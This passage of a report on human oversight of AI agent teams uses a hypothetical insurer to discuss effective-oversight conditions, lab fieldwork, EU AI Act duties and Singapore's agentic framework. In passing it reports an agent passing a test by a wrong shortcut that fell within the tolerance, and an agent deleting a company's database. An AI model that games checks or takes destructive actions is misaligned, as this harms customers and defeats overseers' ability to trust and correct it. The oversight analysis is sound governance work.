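| Keeping unaided skill | Settles claims without agents and passes regular tests on new cases | Moderate for pilots, conflicting for doctors, untested for supervisors of agents |
| Familiarity with the tools | Knows what each agent can do and can pause or rerun a claim without sending a second payment | Weak: some knowledge is clearly necessary, but more experience with agents did not help people find silent defects |

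## What employers and the law must provide

More training can't prevent failures caused by a supervisor's lack of authority, time or records. Suppose the insurer hires a former claims handler who would pass any test of supervisory skill. At two in the afternoon, this supervisor notices that the policy-check agent has refused none of the last 60 claims. Only the head of finance, who is in a meeting until 2:40, can stop payments. By the time the meeting ends, another €30,000 has gone out. A supervisor with the authority to stop payments might still miss the warning because 15 escalations were waiting, or might open a claim to investigate and find that the insurer hadn't kept the customer's message.

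### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The researchers, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They don't divide the conditions between the overseer and the employer, but the insurer has to do so to know what it must fix itself.

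| Condition | What it means | What the person brings | What the employer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Skill with the controls | Authority, and a stop that works |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | Knowledge of claims | The evidence, and time to read it |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action, carry it out and stay attentive | Conscientiousness | A bearable workload, breaks and varied tasks |
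| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and weighs other interests sensibly | Honesty and motivation | Targets that don't reward approving everything |

A supervisor lacks causal power if the stop button is broken, or if the company ignores them when they press it. Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to make the decision. Self-control can fail through no fault of the supervisor, for example when a job is so uneventful that nobody could stay focused.

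Sterz and colleagues also list 16 influences on these conditions and group them under the system's design, the individual and the surroundings. That grouping understates how much depends on the employer. For example, they count exhaustion as an individual factor, but the insurer decides how long a shift lasts and how many requests arrive during it. The person mainly brings expertise and conscientiousness, and the insurer influences even those by choosing whom to hire.

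Intentions depend on the employer too. If the insurer pays its supervisor a bonus for fast settlements, every stopped payment costs the supervisor money. Having to justify decisions can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. If a supervisor has to file a report after overruling an agent but not after agreeing with it, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Faas and colleagues add that good job design can't stop someone with bad intentions, though it may make good intentions more likely.

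Sterz and colleagues also require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a supervisor who couldn't stop a payment, or had no way of knowing it was wrong, is not morally responsible for it. Several people can share responsibility if each meets the conditions. The researchers caution against treating this as a legal definition, since the law varies by country and subject.

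People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than overseers who had one. These results describe how people feel about their role and don't show whether a real choice would make them better at preventing crashes.

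The four conditions are a useful checklist but hard to test as a theory. The programmers who missed 61% of silent defects could edit the code and read the requirements. Sterz and colleagues could reply that those who missed a defect lacked sufficient knowledge, but that would explain the failure only after it happened. They deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. An employer can therefore claim to meet all four conditions without measuring anything.

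### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes people who had most of what these conditions require. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team writes the tasks, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and then examines the results, traces and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

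In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the error only when it reviewed how the agent had reached it.

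The insurer could easily have the same problem. An intake agent that always records the date of the message will usually lead to the right payment, because most policies are in force on both dates. Someone who checks only payments would find nothing wrong until a case like the burst pipe occurred.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. As a quick check, the lead researcher graphed the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the graph can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. This error can occur because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, the labels shift and no error message appears.

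The team also disagreed about how much of the method to write into an agent's instructions. Short instructions made the agent's wrong assumptions easier to see because it had to fill in the method itself, whereas with detailed ones the scientists risked doing the important thinking for it. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more tokens.

Passi and Singh conclude that oversight has four components: knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the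 birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages takes half an hour at 240 words a minute, and a supervisor who doesn't have that time can still pause the agents but won't know when to.

That is why they consider a "human in the loop" an incomplete safeguard. A company can require a person's approval without giving that person the means to judge what they approve. When something goes wrong, the person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame for a failure that others shaped, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

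The fieldwork supports this diagnosis better than it supports any remedy. The team found the fly shortcut because checking agents was its job, and it had the expertise and time to do so. Passi and Singh didn't compare the team with a laboratory that lacked these advantages or measure whether their recommendations reduce errors. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar and the paper with Mitchell, so the three sources are not independent evidence.

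### The case for a named person

If the model's developer, the software vendor, the insurer and the supervisor share responsibility for a wrong payment, each may wait for another to deal with it. A customer whose claim the pipeline wrongly refused needs to reach someone who can read the evidence and reverse the decision. In an emergency, someone has to act before anyone knows the cause, and people may hesitate if they think it is another person's job.

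An agent can't take on this role. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote an apology, but it could not compensate the car rental firms or be fired. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who expect to explain their decisions may also prepare more carefully.

Passi and Singh accept much of this argument. They write that agents will always need human oversight, and they want organisations to specify who can halt a process, revoke an agent's credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result. The remaining disagreement is whether naming someone is enough, and the fieldwork gives good reason to think it isn't.

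It also matters whom the company names as responsible. A manager who personally answers for staffing has more reason to hire a second reviewer than one who can point to the supervisor's name on every approval. The insurer can keep the benefits of named responsibility by naming the person who controls each likely cause of failure, including managers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system, and deployers, which use one in their work. An insurer that builds its own pipeline may be both.

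Article 4 applies to providers and deployers at every level of risk. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", so a company doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers considered the stricter version too burdensome, especially for smaller companies.

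Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 mainly concerns providers. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also identify suitable oversight measures for deployers. Under the version of the article adopted in 2024, overseers must be able, among other things, to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system.

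Article 26 covers deployers and comes closest to the subject of staffing. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendments left these words unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. Deployers must also:

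- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk under the Act;
- report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules they already have under EU financial law.

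Of the four conditions, Article 26 is fairly clear about authority and knowledge, vague about time, and silent on conflicting targets. "Support" could include enough staff, but the article sets no limit on cases per person and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could appoint a trained supervisor with full authority, send them three times as many requests as they can read, and still argue that it complies.

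The July regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would have applied from August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supporting AI literacy (Article 4) | Now |
| Oversight of high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 August 2028 |
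| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies and regulators may disagree about whether a new model or a rewritten instruction in a pipeline counts as a significant change.

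The insurer's pipeline is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the settlement of household claims, and the July regulation didn't amend that annex. Articles 14 and 26 may therefore never apply to this pipeline. But an AI system that evaluated the supervisors' performance could be high-risk, because the annex covers that use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits decisions made solely by automated means, so the insurer should check how that affects the roughly 40 claims its agents refuse each day.

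Articles 14 and 26 don't mention teams of agents. The July regulation uses the term "Agentic AI" only as a category for the organisations that assess whether products comply, so it adds no rule about handoffs or orchestrators.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), directly addresses teams of AI agents. It recommends practices and is not a law. The government launched it in January, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) last updated it in June.

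IMDA warns that people can't predict everything a team of agents will do by testing each agent separately. Two agents may interpret a request differently, or pursue goals that conflict, as when a customer-service agent offers refunds that a revenue-protection agent blocks. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, share as little memory as possible, and each have a unique identity with narrow permissions. A user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has. Companies should review any change to an agent carefully, because it can affect the other agents.

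Every agent's identity should be traceable to an accountable party. IMDA allows that party to be a person, a department or a supervising agent. The insurer should name a person so that customers have someone to call.

IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every workflow at scale. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and gives payments as an example. Approving all of the insurer's 360 daily payments at five minutes each would take 30 hours. But IMDA also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, as the insurer already does. IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action by default if no supervisor can be reached.

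To check that people are still reviewing what they approve, IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule agents and how long they take to decide. It warns that a low override rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping or that the agents are doing well. A careful reviewer at the insurer would correctly reject 2.4% of payments, but only about 0.5% if a program removed most of the errors first. The insurer therefore needs to plant errors to tell whether a low rate is due to careless reviewing. Very short response times are clearer evidence of rubber-stamping, because nobody can trace a payment to the customer's message in ten seconds.

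Dayos, a software company, was one of several that supplied case studies for the framework. It sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Agents handle 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, agents propose a fix and an engineer has to approve it. Agents don't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licensing costs, but the case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well this way of dividing requests works.

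Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The company has a record of who authorised the amount, and the director does not have to approve every salary.

### Authority and staffing at the insurer

At the insurer, any supervisor on duty should be able to stop all payments without asking anyone. A needless one-hour stop delays about 45 payments and, at €20 per delay, costs about €900, while waiting 40 minutes for permission lets €30,000 go out. Restarting should require both the supervisor and the claims manager, because a hasty restart could pay some customers twice. The insurer shouldn't count a reasonable but needless stop against the supervisor, or supervisors will wait longer before stopping payments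 the next time.

Each supervisor should handle at most 40 escalations per shift. At 30, the orchestrator alerts a second reviewer. At 40, it sends new escalations to that reviewer or holds them until the next day, and it slows the intake of new claims.

One supervisor is not enough for everything else the insurer needs to do each day:

| Work | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| 40 escalations at nine minutes | 6 |
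| 150 payment reviews at five minutes | 12.5 |
| Six randomly chosen claims at 20 minutes | 2 |
| Half a day a week of unaided claims work for each of three supervisors | 2.4 |
| Total | 22.9 |

Three supervisors have 24 hours between them, which leaves each about 22 minutes for breaks, notes and watching the pipeline. The insurer must either add a fourth supervisor or accept fewer reviews.

The money lost through unreviewed payments helps to justify the expense. With only one supervisor, at least 126 payments a day would go unreviewed. Even if these average only €1,000, reviewing them would save about €3,000 a day for about €500 of working time, provided reviewers catch 80% of errors. If they caught only 17%, the rate among Anthropic's testers early in a session, the saving would fall to about €640 and barely cover the cost. The insurer should therefore divide the payments among several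 reviewers who have time to read them, rather than give one person a longer day.

### Who answers for a wrong payment

The insurer made the decision and should correct it for the customer, whichever agent or employee caused the mistake. Legal liability depends on the country and the contract. Inside the company, the insurer should assign responsibility using the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, asking who could have prevented the mistake and had the means to know about it.

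| What happened | Who answers inside the company |
|---|---|
| A reviewer had the evidence and enough time but didn't open it | The reviewer |
| Nobody reviewed the payment because the queue was too long | The manager who decides staffing |
| A supervisor changed an instruction without testing it on past claims | The supervisor, and the manager who allowed untested changes |
| A vendor changed the model without telling the insurer | The manager responsible for the contract, who can pursue the vendor |

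Claim 1904 belongs in the third row. The supervisor wrote the rule to use the earliest date, and a trial on past claims with several dates might have exposed the problem. If the insurer had never provided a copy of the pipeline for such trials, the manager would bear most of the responsibility.

To decide such cases fairly, the insurer needs records of both the agents' actions and the conditions people worked under. For each claim, it should keep the customer's original message, what each agent received and produced, and the versions of the model and instructions. For each approval, it should keep the request as the reviewer saw it, the reviewer's name and decision, and how long they took. It should also record every stop and restart, who was on duty, and how many requests were waiting.

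The six-month minimum in Article 26 may be too short, because a customer may dispute a payment later than that. The insurer should set a longer retention period that data protection law allows. If a vendor holds some of the records, the insurer should secure access to them in the contract. Passi and Singh recommend making this a condition of buying the system, because a vendor may be less willing to hand over its logs after a failure.
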